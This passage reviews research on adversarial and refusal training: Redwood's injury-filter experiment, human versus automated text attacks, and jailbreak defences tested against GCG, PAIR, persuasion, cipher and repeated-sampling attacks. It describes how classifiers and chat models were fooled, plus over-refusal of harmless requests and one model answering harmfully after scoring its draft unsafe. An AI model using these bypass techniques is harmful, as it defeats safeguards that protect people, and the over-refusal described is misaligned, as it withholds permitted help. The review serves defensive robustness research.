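The last column takes account of how the filter works. If the classifier rejects most continuations of a particular excerpt, the language model has to propose many before one gets through, and each injurious one is another chance for the classifier to make a mistake. The researchers therefore gave each excerpt a weight of

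w = 1 / (share of its continuations that the classifier accepts),

so an excerpt with one acceptable continuation in twenty counts twenty times as much as one where the classifier accepts everything. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the injurious sentences accepted, divided by the total weight of all the sentences accepted. Without a filter, about 2,400 sentences in 100,000 contained an injury.

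The differences between the classifiers are far too small to be meaningful. Even if adversarial training had halved the number of failures, this test would probably not have detected it. By a rough calculation, detecting a reduction of that size would take about a million labelled examples. Ziegler and colleagues also compared the classifiers at looser thresholds, where all of them missed more injuries, and again saw no meaningful difference.

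So there was no sign of the losses that Kaushik and colleagues found on ordinary questions. But attacks made up only 11% of the final classifier's training data, and the ordinary test examples came from the same narrow source as the rest. The researchers had accidentally trained the language model on a small alphabetical slice of the story archive, which included a great deal of fan fiction about the teenage spy Alex Rider. The test didn't measure how the classifier would do on other kinds of text, such as news reports or medical notes.

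To achieve this reliability, the filter also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. This barely reduced quality in story writing. People preferred filtered continuations to unfiltered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. In an interview, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022), Ziegler agreed that maintaining quality was easier here than in a task with fewer acceptable outputs, since a story can continue in many equally good ways.

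### Old weaknesses and new ones

Retraining might fix some weaknesses but create others, which attackers would then target instead. To check for this, the researchers saved the successful rewrites against each classifier as a separate test set and ran all four classifiers on every set.

The attacks that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on all the earlier classifiers, including the baseline. If the final classifier's weaknesses were mostly new, the baseline should have caught many of these attacks. The final classifier did catch many of the attacks that had fooled the earlier ones. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that most of its remaining weaknesses had been there from the start.

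A test made up of one classifier's failures makes every other classifier look better than it is, so the comparison has to run in both directions. The final classifier caught attacks that had fooled the baseline much more often than the baseline caught attacks that had fooled the final classifier, which is evidence of real improvement on this kind of attack.

It is weaker evidence that retraining creates no new failures. All four classifiers started from the same pretrained model and shared most of their ordinary training data, so they probably had many weaknesses in common. Contractors facing the final classifier also tended to describe injuries so indirectly that almost any classifier might miss them, and they could reveal only the weaknesses that their methods reached.

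The ordinary test set contains one small counterexample. The final classifier missed two injuries there. The baseline also missed one of them, a vague remark about a "past life", but caught the other, in which someone tells a character that he didn't look so good the last time they met. Missing the second injury is strictly a new failure, though the character might only have been drunk. The final classifier did catch a reference to a character's death that the other three classifiers missed.

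Retraining might also have created new false alarms. The final classifier rejected no larger a share of harmless sentences than the baseline did, but it rejected all 100 continuations for 13 of 5,000 excerpts, compared with 4 for the baseline. Both counts are small, and rejecting every continuation may often have been reasonable, because many of these excerpts break off just as something violent is happening.

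### A blatant failure

In September 2022, the researchers published a reassessment of the project, saying that their original announcement had been too positive. By then, one of them had spent about 40 minutes using the software to write a continuation that opens "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". It follows a quiet conversation about a garden and ends with an unrelated list of patrol boats and other security measures. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to accept the continuation.

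This failure is more serious than most of those in the timed test. The contractors' successes against the final classifier often barely counted as injuries. In the worst of a sample of ten, a character in the afterlife sees her father smiling at her, which implies that he has died. In the worst of ten that fooled the baseline, a character insists that he is fine and is told that the injured hand was his only one. A researcher who didn't know which classifier each example had fooled rated the severity and clarity of the injuries from 1 to 10. The ratings averaged 6.0 for the baseline and 4.6 for the final classifier, but with only ten examples each, the difference could be due to chance.

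The exploding eyes show that obvious injuries could still get past the classifier after adversarial training. Ziegler and colleagues note that members of their own team found clearer failures than the contractors did, partly because the two groups searched differently. Both groups had the same software, so the classifier lacked protection against an unfamiliar way of using that software.

The researchers also found that the classifier had barely learned from the tool-assisted rewrites. They tested it on rewrites held out from training, this time counting any score above 50% as a prediction of injury. It classified more than 99% of them as harmless, although 79% of the rewrites in the training set had been labelled positive. It seems unlikely that the classifier had memorised the training rewrites, since training made only one pass through the data, with some examples repeated, but a test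 on held-out examples can't rule this out.

These results are compatible with the doubled attack times because the timed test used a threshold of about 0.2%, so training could lengthen attacks just by raising their scores from slightly below that level to slightly above it. After training, the classifier gave such examples slightly higher scores but still rated nearly all of them harmless.

### Telltale signs

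The researchers suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising "telltale signs" of their attacks and becoming more likely to flag text that contained them. Swapping words to lower a score often produces strange prose. In one rewriting session, a character hopes to "perchance encounter" someone. A classifier could learn to associate such prose with injuries without getting better at detecting the injuries themselves.

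The training data would have rewarded such a shortcut. Only 10% of ordinary examples were injurious, compared with 62% of tool-assisted rewrites. Recognising a rewrite, and nothing else about it, should therefore multiply the odds of an injury by

(0.62 / 0.38) / (0.10 / 0.90) ≈ 15.

A sentence that would otherwise score 0.1%, and pass, would then score about 1.5% and be rejected. Its score would still be far below 50%, as it was for nearly all the held-out rewrites. This is only an illustration, since it assumes that the style of the text is independent of the other features the classifier uses, but it shows that recognition alone could produce results like those in the timed test.

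The slower attacks by people who weren't using the software are some evidence that recognition doesn't explain everything, since those attacks carried no signs of the software. Unaided attacks may have had signs of their own, however. Surge AI, which supplied many of the contractors, describes two of their favourite methods. One was to state that something must happen to prevent an injury and then that it didn't happen. The other was to describe the injury poetically, with "wine-colored wetness" in place of blood. A classifier could learn to flag flowery language as easily as odd substitutions.

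The paraphrases are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Only 21% of them were injurious, so recognising a text as a paraphrase should multiply the odds that it is injurious by only about 2.4. GPT-3's prose also presumably lacks the quirks of text that a person has edited word by word. Yet adding the paraphrases to the training data made tool-assisted attacks take longer. This evidence is also weak, because the size of the improvement is uncertain and the paraphrases kept the contractors' ways of implying an injury.

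The cross-test of attack sets can't resolve this question because every set came from the same software. A direct check would have been to edit harmless text in the same way and see whether the final classifier rejected it more often than the baseline did.

### Possible reasons for the weak results

Ziegler and colleagues thought their classifier was too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. Its failure to fit the rewrites supports this, as does an informal experiment in which repeating the adversarial examples three to five times more often made almost no difference. Repetition should have helped if the classifier had merely seen too few of them. GPT-3, a much larger model, recognised the injury in the exploding-eyes example when asked to go through the text step by step, but nobody had searched for text that fooled GPT-3. The researchers expected larger models to perform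 better but to remain in much the same situation.

The adversarial training examples may also have been too ambiguous to help the classifier recognise obvious injuries. The contractors were told to get the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they tended to write borderline cases. People labelling the adversarial test examples disagreed on 10.2% of them, compared with 0.4% of the ordinary ones. This explanation fits the classifier's failure on the man whose eyes explode better than the model's size does, since the training data contained few, if any, attacks that combined such a clear injury with so much distracting text.

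The definition of injury made this worse. Ziegler told Filan that the team should have used a narrow definition for testing and a broader one for training, to create a margin of safety. Instead, the team used the same broad definition for both, so the test counted doubtful cases as failures. A mistake in preparing the test data also removed the option to answer "unsure". The measured times therefore partly reflect how quickly people could find arguable cases, and clear injuries may have taken much longer to find against either classifier.

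Finally, the researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites, and many contractors found a simple trick and kept reusing it. After the update, the time per successful attack rose from 13 minutes to 22, so retraining made the existing tricks less effective. The researchers argue that with more frequent updates, attacks with telltale signs would have stopped working, and contractors would have had to write examples that looked like ordinary stories. The classifier would then have had to learn about injuries, because nothing else would have distinguished the attacks from ordinary stories.

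In the twenty-round study by Wallace and colleagues, repeated updates eventually helped, but only on familiar passages, so frequent updates may not be enough. They also would not help a classifier too small to learn from the examples it already had.

Redwood's researchers did not test these explanations separately. They said the project did not properly demonstrate that adversarial training fails, because their own choices could explain the poor results. That is fair if the question is what the method can achieve at its best. But someone deciding whether to rely on it today should expect compromises like a small set of borderline attacks and a single update, because any team has a limited budget. Under those conditions, the experiment is good evidence that attack times can double while blatant failures remain.

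Ziegler told Filan that the team would next work on simpler tasks in which a program could recognise failures, so that the team could try out attacks and training methods faster. Other researchers have also given attackers software. In *Models in the Loop*, for instance, a language model suggested questions to the writers, though mainly to collect better training data. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have repeated Redwood's comparison using a larger classifier, clear-cut injuries and frequent retraining.

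## Human-written and machine-generated attacks tested against each other

Redwood's software suggested replacement words, but a person chose among them. Programs can also write attacks without human help, and can easily produce hundreds of thousands. In tests on text classifiers and question-answering models, training on human attacks gave almost no protection against simple automated ones, and training on simple automated attacks gave little protection against human ones. Attacks from programs that imitate human writers have been much more useful as training data.

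### Swapping words

The best-known automated attacks on text classifiers replace words. TextFooler, a widely used program, ranks the words of an ordinary example by how much they affect the model's answer, then replaces the most important ones with near-synonyms found by comparing numerical representations of word meanings. Other programs differ mainly in where the replacements come from. BERT-Attack uses words that BERT predicts would fit the context, and TextBugger introduces typing errors such as "fo01ish".

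These methods assume that the substitutions leave the correct answer unchanged, which is often false. For *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues applied TextFooler to the first round of Adversarial NLI and checked 100 of the resulting hypotheses by hand. Only 51 still had the right label. In one that didn't, a statement about the music project Big Data became one about "Massive Data". In another, the label was still correct despite the poor English when "None of the soldiers agreed with the names given to the camp" became "None of the soldiers countersigned with the names gave to the campground".

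In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark called AdvGLUE by running many such attacks on five language tasks and rejecting about 90% of the output. Their abstract attributes these rejections to changed meanings and confused annotators, but the body of the paper reports that automatic filters first removed 60–80% of the examples for failing to fool other models or changing too many words. Human annotators then rejected roughly 50–70% of what was left, which is closer to the error rate that Sinha and colleagues found.

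### From human attacks to automated ones

Sinha and colleagues tested three versions of BERT on the 51 correctly labelled TextFooler examples and on human attacks. One had trained only on ordinary inference data, and the others had also trained on one or two rounds of human attacks. The table shows the attack success rate in percent.

| Attacks | Ordinary data only | Round 1 added | Rounds 1 and 2 added |
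| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human, round 1 | 78 | 56 | 47 |
| Human, round 2 | 73 | 67 | 58 |
| Human, round 3 | 71 | 71 | 62 |
| TextFooler | 96 | 98 | 94 |

The three TextFooler figures differ by one example each, so the changes are not meaningful. The sample is small but large enough to rule out a big improvement, because with 48 successes in 51 attempts, the attack's true success rate after two rounds of training is probably between 84% and 99%. The researchers made the TextFooler examples by altering first-round human attacks, so the retrained models had probably seen many of the originals and still failed on the reworded versions.

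The researchers used a fixed set of TextFooler examples instead of generating new ones against each model. A program that searched for weaknesses in the retrained models would presumably have fooled them at least as often.

Evidence from question answering supports the same conclusion. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* includes tests in which a program makes small edits that shouldn't affect the model's answer. The table shows the percentage of these tests that RoBERTa failed. The human attacks were 30,000 questions that had fooled earlier models, and the synthetic ones came from a generator trained partly on those questions.

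| Edit | SQuAD only | Human attacks added | Synthetic attacks also added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbouring letters swapped in the question | 12.5 | 12.8 | 7.0 |
| Contraction in the question ("What's" for "What is") | 3.6 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Random sentence added to the passage | 14.9 | 14.5 | 6.3 |
| Personal name changed throughout | 9.1 | 10.2 | 4.8 |
| Place name changed throughout | 15.0 | 14.6 | 8.2 |

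Training on the human-written attacks made almost no difference to any of these failures, while adding the synthetic questions cut most of them by about half. The edits are random, so this test is milder than an attack that searches for the model's weak points.

AdvGLUE combines automated attacks with human-written ones, so it would be a good test of this kind of transfer, but Wang and colleagues trained all their models on ordinary data. They found the human-written examples among the hardest. DeBERTa, for instance, correctly classified 65% of the examples that replaced words with near-synonyms but only 23% of those from Adversarial NLI. The first figure averages over several tasks, some with only two possible labels, so the real difference in difficulty is probably smaller.

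Later evaluations leave the same gap because they measure the robustness of existing models and don't compare one model with and without human attacks in its training data. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) used AdvGLUE and the third round of Adversarial NLI. AdvGLUE's successor, AdvGLUE++, covers larger models such as GPT-4, according to the survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025). *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed language models, uses AdvGLUE++ to measure how far accuracy falls under attack.

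### From automated attacks to human ones

Sinha and colleagues also tested transfer in the other direction, from machine-generated attacks to human-written ones. They took the BERT model trained on ordinary data and round one and trained it further on TextFooler examples. Its accuracy fell from 32.5% to 27.9% on the human attacks from round two and rose from 29.4% to 30.3% on those from round three. Training on BERT-Attack examples instead gave 29.0% and 31.3%. None of these scores was better than guessing, so none of the models could handle the later attacks.

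The paper concludes that training on such attacks makes models less robust to human-written ones, but the TextFooler result is weak evidence for this. After training on TextFooler attacks, BERT's accuracy on ordinary examples fell from 82% to 13% on SNLI and from 77% to 7% on MultiNLI. A model that had merely forgotten the task would score around 33%, so a score of 7% suggests that something went wrong in the training, perhaps because of the many incorrect labels.

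A separate experiment avoids the problem of wrong labels. *InfoBERT* (2020) includes results for FreeLB, a training method that leaves the text unchanged but slightly alters the numbers representing each word in ways that increase the model's error. With FreeLB, BERT's accuracy on TextFooler examples rose from 0% to 47% for SNLI and 60% for MultiNLI. TextFooler had built these examples to fool the original BERT, so most of that rise is the usual recovery from zero. On examples built to fool RoBERTa, BERT's gains were 5.6 and 7.0 points. On the human-written attacks in Adversarial NLI, BERT improved by only 0.9 points, from 26.5% to 27.4%.

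Automated perturbations appear to help more when the model also trains on human-written attacks. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) applied similar perturbations during pretraining, then trained the models on ordinary data and all three rounds of Adversarial NLI. It reports that RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.0%, but *InfoBERT* lists the baseline as 53.7%, which would make the gain only 3.3 points. In a fairer comparison, a smaller BERT model scored 50.1% with the perturbations and 47.8% without them, after about the same pretraining time.

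Training on one automated attack doesn't reliably protect a model against others either. In *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension*, Maharana and Bansal (2020) trained RoBERTa on SQuAD passages into which a program had inserted one misleading sentence. The table shows the model's F1 on other automated attacks.

| Attack used for testing | No attacks in training | One misleading sentence in training |
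| --- | --- | --- |
| Two misleading sentences | 45.3 | 76.5 |
| Synonyms in the sentence containing the answer | 72.0 | 77.3 |
| Reworded question | 43.7 | 45.2 |
| Misleading sentence added and real answer removed | 77.8 | 70.9 |

The model improved greatly on an attack closely related to the one it was trained on, but got worse on an attack where the right response was to give no answer. So the similarity between two attacks may matter more than whether a person or a program made them. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) found that people substituting words themselves performed about as well as algorithms against a sentiment classifier, and much more efficiently, though their changes preserved the original sentiment less well. Part of the gap between human and automated attacks in the other studies may exist because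 people in those studies could write whatever they liked.

### Programs that imitate human attackers

Sinha and colleagues got better results with two methods that trained a text generator, T5, on the 16,946 human attacks in the first round's training set.

In direct imitation, T5 learns to reproduce the hypothesis that a person wrote for a given passage and label. It can then produce many new hypotheses for the same passage, but their labels are often wrong, since a hypothesis meant to contradict the passage may not do so.

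The second method, imitation with controlled exploration (ICE), is meant to correct this while T5 generates the text. A small classifier reads T5's internal activations and estimates which label fits the unfinished hypothesis. Before each new word, ICE adjusts T5 slightly, in ten steps, to make the intended label more likely. The generated hypotheses mostly recombine phrases from the human attacks. For example, ICE produced "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016" from one hypothesis about Nassau County's population and another about Crystal Mountain Resort.

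The researchers then trained BERT further on the generated examples. As a control, they used the same methods to imitate ordinary hypotheses from SNLI and MultiNLI. The table shows accuracy on human-written attacks.

| Further training of BERT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| Direct imitation of ordinary data | 22.9 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| ICE, ordinary data | 33.9 | 33.7 | 33.5 |
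| Direct imitation of round 1 | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| ICE, round 1 | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

Imitating human attacks raised accuracy on round two by 6.6 or 10.9 points, while imitating ordinary data did little or nothing. Further training on the original round-one attacks didn't help either. Adding the 45,000 real training examples from round two gave 41.6% accuracy on that round and 38.4% on round three. Using old attacks, ICE therefore protected the model about as well as a new round of human-written examples did. ICE's round-two score is uncertain, with a standard error of 2.9 points over three runs.

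These gains could come from better inference or from wording that hints at the label. Only 39% of the direct imitations had the right label, compared with the third that would be right if labels were random. T5 may have learned which wording goes with each label in the human attacks without learning to make the label true. BERT could then have learned the same clues from the imitations. Such clues are useful on the later rounds, where Nie and colleagues' RoBERTa did nearly as well without the passages. This explanation is less convincing for ICE, whose labels were right 78% of the time.

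The imitations also reduced accuracy on ordinary data. Training on round one had already lowered BERT's accuracy from 90% to 82% on SNLI and from 86% to 77% on MultiNLI. ICE lowered these scores further, to 75% and 66%. Nie and colleagues found no such loss when they trained on ordinary data and human attacks together, so mixing in ordinary examples might have prevented the drop.

On hate speech, the benefit barely extended to later attacks. The measure was the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen hateful entry above a harmless one. ICE examples based on round two raised that probability from 0.76 to 0.83 on that round, but only from 0.78 to 0.80 on round three and from 0.77 to 0.79 on round four. Both later gains are about the size of their standard errors.

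### How many human attacks the imitation needs

According to the paper's introduction, its methods work with as few as 500 human examples, but this holds only for round three. When T5 learned direct imitation from 500 attacks, BERT scored 32.6% on round three but 30.8% on round two, below the 32.5% it had scored on round two without any imitations. With 1,024 attacks, BERT scored 36.5% on round two and 36.1% on round three, so about 1,000 is the smallest number that helped on both. With 100 or 200, there was no real gain on either.

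Even 1,000 is an optimistic estimate for a team starting from nothing, because only the generator was short of data in this experiment. The BERT model being retrained had already learned from all 16,946 human attacks.

The number of generated examples also affected accuracy. With a generator trained on every human attack, accuracy on round two rose from 31.6% with 1,000 generated examples to 39.1% with 850,000, or about 50 for each human attack. Doubling that number lowered accuracy slightly. These figures vary considerably between experiments, so neither threshold is precise.

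### Poor predictors of a useful attack

None of three common measures of automated attacks (success rate, label accuracy and similarity to real attacks) reliably identified the best training data. The direct imitations protected BERT much better than the TextFooler examples did, even though the TextFooler examples had the highest success rate, were correctly labelled more often than the imitations and were closer to the human attacks in round two by a statistical measure of text similarity.

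A method that changes only a few words will produce text resembling the original attacks, whether or not a model learns anything new from the changes. A high success rate can also come from odd wording that human attackers never use. However, the suspected fault in the TextFooler training complicates this comparison, and the correlations that Sinha and colleagues report come from only a handful of datasets. Those correlations fail to show that the three measures predict usefulness, but this doesn't establish that the measures are irrelevant.

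Correct labels can clearly matter within a single method. In the question-answering study, six models answered each synthetic question, and the researchers used the models' agreement to correct or discard the intended answer. This raised EM on questions that had fooled BERT from 34.9 to 47.5, with slightly fewer training questions.

### New attackers against synthetic training

Sinha and colleagues didn't ask anyone to attack their retrained models. The later rounds came from people attacking other models, so new attackers might have found ways around the extra protection. The question-answering study did have people attack its retrained models. It trained RoBERTa first on synthetic data and then on the human-written questions. The synthetic data consisted of 314,811 questions about SQuAD passages, and the largest version added another 1.5 million about other Wikipedia passages.

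The researchers randomly assigned each crowdworker to one of four models without telling them which one. Workers earned $0.20 per question and a $0.50 bonus for each confirmed model error. Between 30 and 40 people attacked each model.

| Training data | Questions that fooled the model |
| --- | --- |
| SQuAD | 20.7% |
| Human attacks added | 17.6% |
| Synthetic attacks on SQuAD passages also added | 8.8% |
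| Synthetic attacks on other passages also added | 12.3% |

Training on the 30,000 human attacks lowered new attackers' success rate by only 3.1 points, which could be chance with so few attackers. The same data raised RoBERTa's EM from 30.9 to 54.8 on held-out questions that had fooled BERT. Adding synthetic questions then halved new attackers' success rate, but raised EM on the held-out questions by only another 3.9 points. Scores on old attacks therefore poorly predicted how a model would do against new ones, overstating the benefit of the human attacks and understating that of the synthetic questions.

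Synthetic questions also improved results on nine of the twelve MRQA datasets, although one of the twelve is SQuAD itself. The largest gain was 8.8 F1 points, on SearchQA. This is some evidence that volume helps, but the final tests included no model trained on an equal number of ordinary synthetic questions. An earlier experiment did use the same number of synthetic questions, 87,598, in each condition. On the questions that had fooled BERT, RoBERTa's EM was 22.4 when the question generator was trained on ordinary questions and 31.1 when it was trained on human attacks, so the content of the questions mattered as well as their number.

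The evidence on variety is mixed. Methods for making the generator's wording more diverse had little effect. A wider range of passages raised F1 from 60.0 to 63.1 on NewsQA and from 29.5 to 34.3 on SearchQA, but lowered it from 70.2 to 65.5 on TriviaQA. The same 1.5 million questions appear to have made the model somewhat easier for new attackers to fool.

Maharana and Bansal provide better evidence for mixing different kinds of attack. They trained RoBERTa on SQuAD with an equal mix of automated attacks, which raised its F1 by 1.4 points on NewsQA and 1.8 on TriviaQA but lowered it by 2.2 on SQuAD. When an algorithm chose the proportions, the gains on the two new datasets grew to 4.0 and 5.0 points. The algorithm needed a small sample of questions from each new dataset, which a developer preparing for unknown inputs wouldn't have.

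## Jailbreak training in language models and unfamiliar attacks

In chat models, training on one type of attack often protects against others, sometimes almost completely. But ordinary refusal examples that contain no attacks can provide most of this protection, and the protection shrinks when attackers adapt to the trained model. Training on attacks can also make the model refuse harmless requests. There is especially little evidence about human-written attacks, because most recent studies train on synthetic ones.

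### From red-teamers to optimised text

Developers usually defend against jailbreaks with refusal training. In the basic version, they fine-tune the model on a mix of harmful requests paired with short refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Human red-teamers supplied much of the early training data. In 2022, for example, Anthropic paid crowdworkers to get harmful replies from its early assistants and used the conversations in training.

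A year later, Zou, Wang and colleagues published an automated attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG adds a string of text to a harmful request and uses the model's gradients to find changes to the string that make a harmful answer more likely. One version optimises a single string against several requests and models at once, so that it may also work on models whose internals the attacker can't see. The strings often look like gibberish, unlike anything a red-teamer would write.

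Studies now test several broad types of jailbreak. People write some prompts that rely on role-play or other social engineering, and programs such as GCG optimise strings. In PAIR, a second language model writes a prompt, reads the target's answer and tries again. Other attacks encode or translate the request, or spread it over a long conversation, as crowdworkers did when attacking earlier classifiers.

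### Plain refusals and reasoned ones

Basic refusal training works well on plain harmful requests and badly on jailbreaks. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1 on 5,000 plain harmful requests and 30,000 harmless ones, with answers written by GPT-4o. None of the harmful requests was a jailbreak, so every type of jailbreak in the test was unfamiliar to the models.

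The researchers also trained versions of both models on examples of reasoning from GPT-4o. GPT-4o followed written guidelines to work through each harmful request step by step, reflect on its reasoning, score its safety, and refuse based on that score. They then removed the guidelines from the examples so that the models would learn to reason this way without being told to. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

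| Test attack | 8B, plain refusals | 70B, plain refusals | 8B, reasons | 70B, reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (plain harmful requests) | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 45.5 | 70.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Pretended cipher | 58.0 | 94.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Past tense | 50.0 | 40.0 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| Persuasion | 92.0 | 72.0 | 44.0 | 38.0 |
| PAIR | 96.0 | 94.0 | 68.0 | 58.0 |

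Training on reasons lowered the average success rate across the five jailbreak types from 68% to 27% for the smaller model and from 74% to 24% for the larger one. This is good evidence that what a model learns about a request from its training data can matter more than whether the data includes the attacks the model will face. Still, persuasion and PAIR often succeeded against both models.

Both models were base models with no chat or safety training before fine-tuning, and the study does not report how often attacks succeeded against them at that stage. The results therefore show how often attacks still succeeded after training on plain refusals, but not how much that training reduced the success rate.

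Another experiment, with a smaller training set, suggests that reasoning alone wasn't enough. Human-written jailbreaks succeeded 31.5% of the time after training on plain refusals and 30.0% after training on reasoning without self-checking. Adding reflection and safety scores lowered this to 11.0%, and requiring the final answer to follow from the score lowered it to 4.5%. In one example, a model trained without this last requirement scored its own draft 0.0 for safety and then gave the harmful answer anyway.

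The benefit was also smaller for a model that had already had extensive safety training. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the chat version of a slightly older Meta model, training on reasons cut the success rate of past-tense attacks from 21% to 6%, but cut that of persuasion attacks only from 32% to 26%. Two methods that train a model's internal activations did better, with success rates of 2% to 4% for both attacks. Latent adversarial training disturbs the activations during training, and representation rerouting redirects activations that lead to harmful output.

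Wang and colleagues report that training on reasons didn't reduce average scores for maths, coding and tool use. Those scores don't measure over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, often because they sound harmful. A model that looks for danger in every request could easily over-refuse more often.

### One attack type at a time

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of human-written and automated attacks as training data. It tested five chat models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, from the Llama, DeepSeek, OpenChat, Vicuna and Gemma families. The method leaves a model's weights unchanged. It learns to strengthen or weaken the output of a fifth of the model's attention heads (components that carry information between words) by an amount that depends on the prompt.

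In one experiment, the researchers trained three versions of this defence for each model. Each version used 15 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 15 harmless prompts paired with the model's usual answers. The harmful prompts were all plain requests in the first version, all human-crafted jailbreaks in the second and all GCG attacks in the third. The table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over the five models. The last row shows the over-refusal rate on 250 harmless prompts that sound harmful.

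| Test prompts | No defence | Plain requests | Human-crafted jailbreaks | GCG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain harmful requests | 9.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Human-crafted jailbreaks | 42.8 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| GCG | 30.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Five other optimised attacks | 25.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| PAIR | 51.1 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 7.7 |
| Over-refusal | 8.6 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.4 |

Training on plain requests alone lowered the success rate of PAIR, an automated attack, from 51.1% to 6.2%. Training on human-crafted jailbreaks lowered it to 1.5%. The plain requests serve as the standard data in this comparison, so only 4.7 points of the 49.6-point drop count as transfer from human-crafted jailbreaks. On the five other optimised attacks, the transfer gain is only 1 point.

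Models trained on GCG attacks resisted PAIR and human-crafted jailbreaks slightly less well than models trained on plain requests. PAIR produces readable prompts that often resemble human ones, which may explain why training on human-crafted jailbreaks worked better against it. Similarity between attacks seemed to matter in question answering too.

Training on 15 plain requests helped much more here than training on 5,000 did for the Llama models in the study by Wang and colleagues, partly because the models' starting points were very different. The five chat models already refused about 90% of plain harmful requests, so the defence only had to make an existing behaviour more likely. The two studies also used different attacks and training methods, so their success rates aren't directly comparable.

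Some of the harmful prompts in the "human-crafted" data may also be synthetic text based on human ideas. The prompts came from four public collections, including WildJailbreak (2024), in which a language model combined tactics from real users' chats. With only 15 harmful prompts per version, the choice of examples could also have affected the smaller differences in the table.

These low success rates came with little over-refusal, but the same study shows that low rates can be misleading by themselves. The researchers also fine-tuned all of each model's weights on 30 examples, with the harmful ones drawn equally from the three types. Attacks on these models succeeded less than 4% of the time on average. But the models gave helpful answers to only 25% of ordinary harmless requests, and OpenChat answered 2 of 500. Four of the five models also fell to roughly chance on a multiple-choice test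 of general knowledge. The fine-tuning had evidently damaged the models, so these results are a poor guide to what careful fine-tuning can do.

### When the attacker adapts

The attacks in the table weren't prepared against the defended models. Obidov and colleagues also ran GCG and PAIR directly against models trained on plain requests, which let both attacks adjust to the defence. GCG's average success rate rose from 4.4% to 11.1%, and PAIR's from 6.2% to 18.5%.

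Llama-3.1 lost the most protection against PAIR. The defence appeared to reduce the attack's success rate from 28.5% to 1.7%, but the rate rose to 21.7% when PAIR could respond to the defended model, so three quarters of the apparent protection was lost. The researchers didn't repeat this test on the versions trained with human-crafted jailbreaks, so PAIR's 1.5% success rate against those could be a similar underestimate.

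An attacker can also simply ask again. If each answer to a prompt has an independent probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, at least one of twenty attempts would succeed about 64% of the time. A test that samples one answer per prompt would measure a success rate of about 5%.

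Wang and colleagues sampled up to 128 answers to each prompt and kept the safest, to test whether a model trained on plain refusals could ever respond safely to unfamiliar attacks. With 64 answers, the success rate of human-written jailbreaks against the 8B model fell from 45.5% to 5.0%. They conclude that the model already has the knowledge it needs to refuse but doesn't use it reliably. That is encouraging for designing better training, but it offers no protection by itself, because a real attacker who samples repeatedly keeps the most harmful answer.

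The way researchers judge answers can affect the measured success rate even more than the number of attempts does. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attacks on three open models. Attacks in languages with little training data had an average success rate of 96.0% when answers were judged by matching keywords, but 2.7% when another language model judged them using stricter instructions. Presumably many answers contained neither a standard refusal phrase nor anything useful to an attacker. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks. Success rates from different studies therefore can't be compared unless the studies judged answers in the same way. Even comparing a model before and after training can mislead if the training mainly changes how the model words its refusals.

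### New variants and new families

Synthetic data can greatly increase the protection a developer gets from a few observed attacks, provided that later attacks use the same strategies. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, started with just one example of each of six strategies. They had a language model write about 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at different harmful requests. They then used these imitations, together with harmless prompts, to fine-tune a filter that checks prompts before they reach the chat model.

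The filter reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same kind more than 240-fold, averaged over GPT-4o and two smaller models. It reduced the success rate of altered attacks, such as an encoding attack that used a different code, more than 15-fold. Simple text-matching rules worked well on the original attacks, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered ones than the fine-tuned filter did, so the filter had learned more than particular strings.

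However, the altered attacks still used the six known strategies. The researchers didn't train the filter on five strategies and test it on the sixth, which would have shown whether it could stop a new one. The filter's false alarm rate barely rose, but they measured this on WildChat, a collection of real users' prompts that had also supplied the harmless training examples. The filter might have been less accurate on harmless prompts from elsewhere.

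In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied synthetic attacks to a larger commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its thinking mode turned off. They wrapped harmful requests in several kinds of jailbreak, such as role-play or a long list of harmless requests. They kept the cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one, then trained it to respond to the wrapped request as it had to the plain one. This gave them at most 1,330 training examples per model, and no one had to write any refusals.

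After training, the attack success rate on ClearHarm, a collection of clearly harmful requests, fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. The average across ClearHarm and a second test based on human-annotated jailbreak attempts was 5.7%. The researchers deliberately combined familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks in the tests but didn't report them separately, so the results can't show how well the model resisted the unfamiliar ones.

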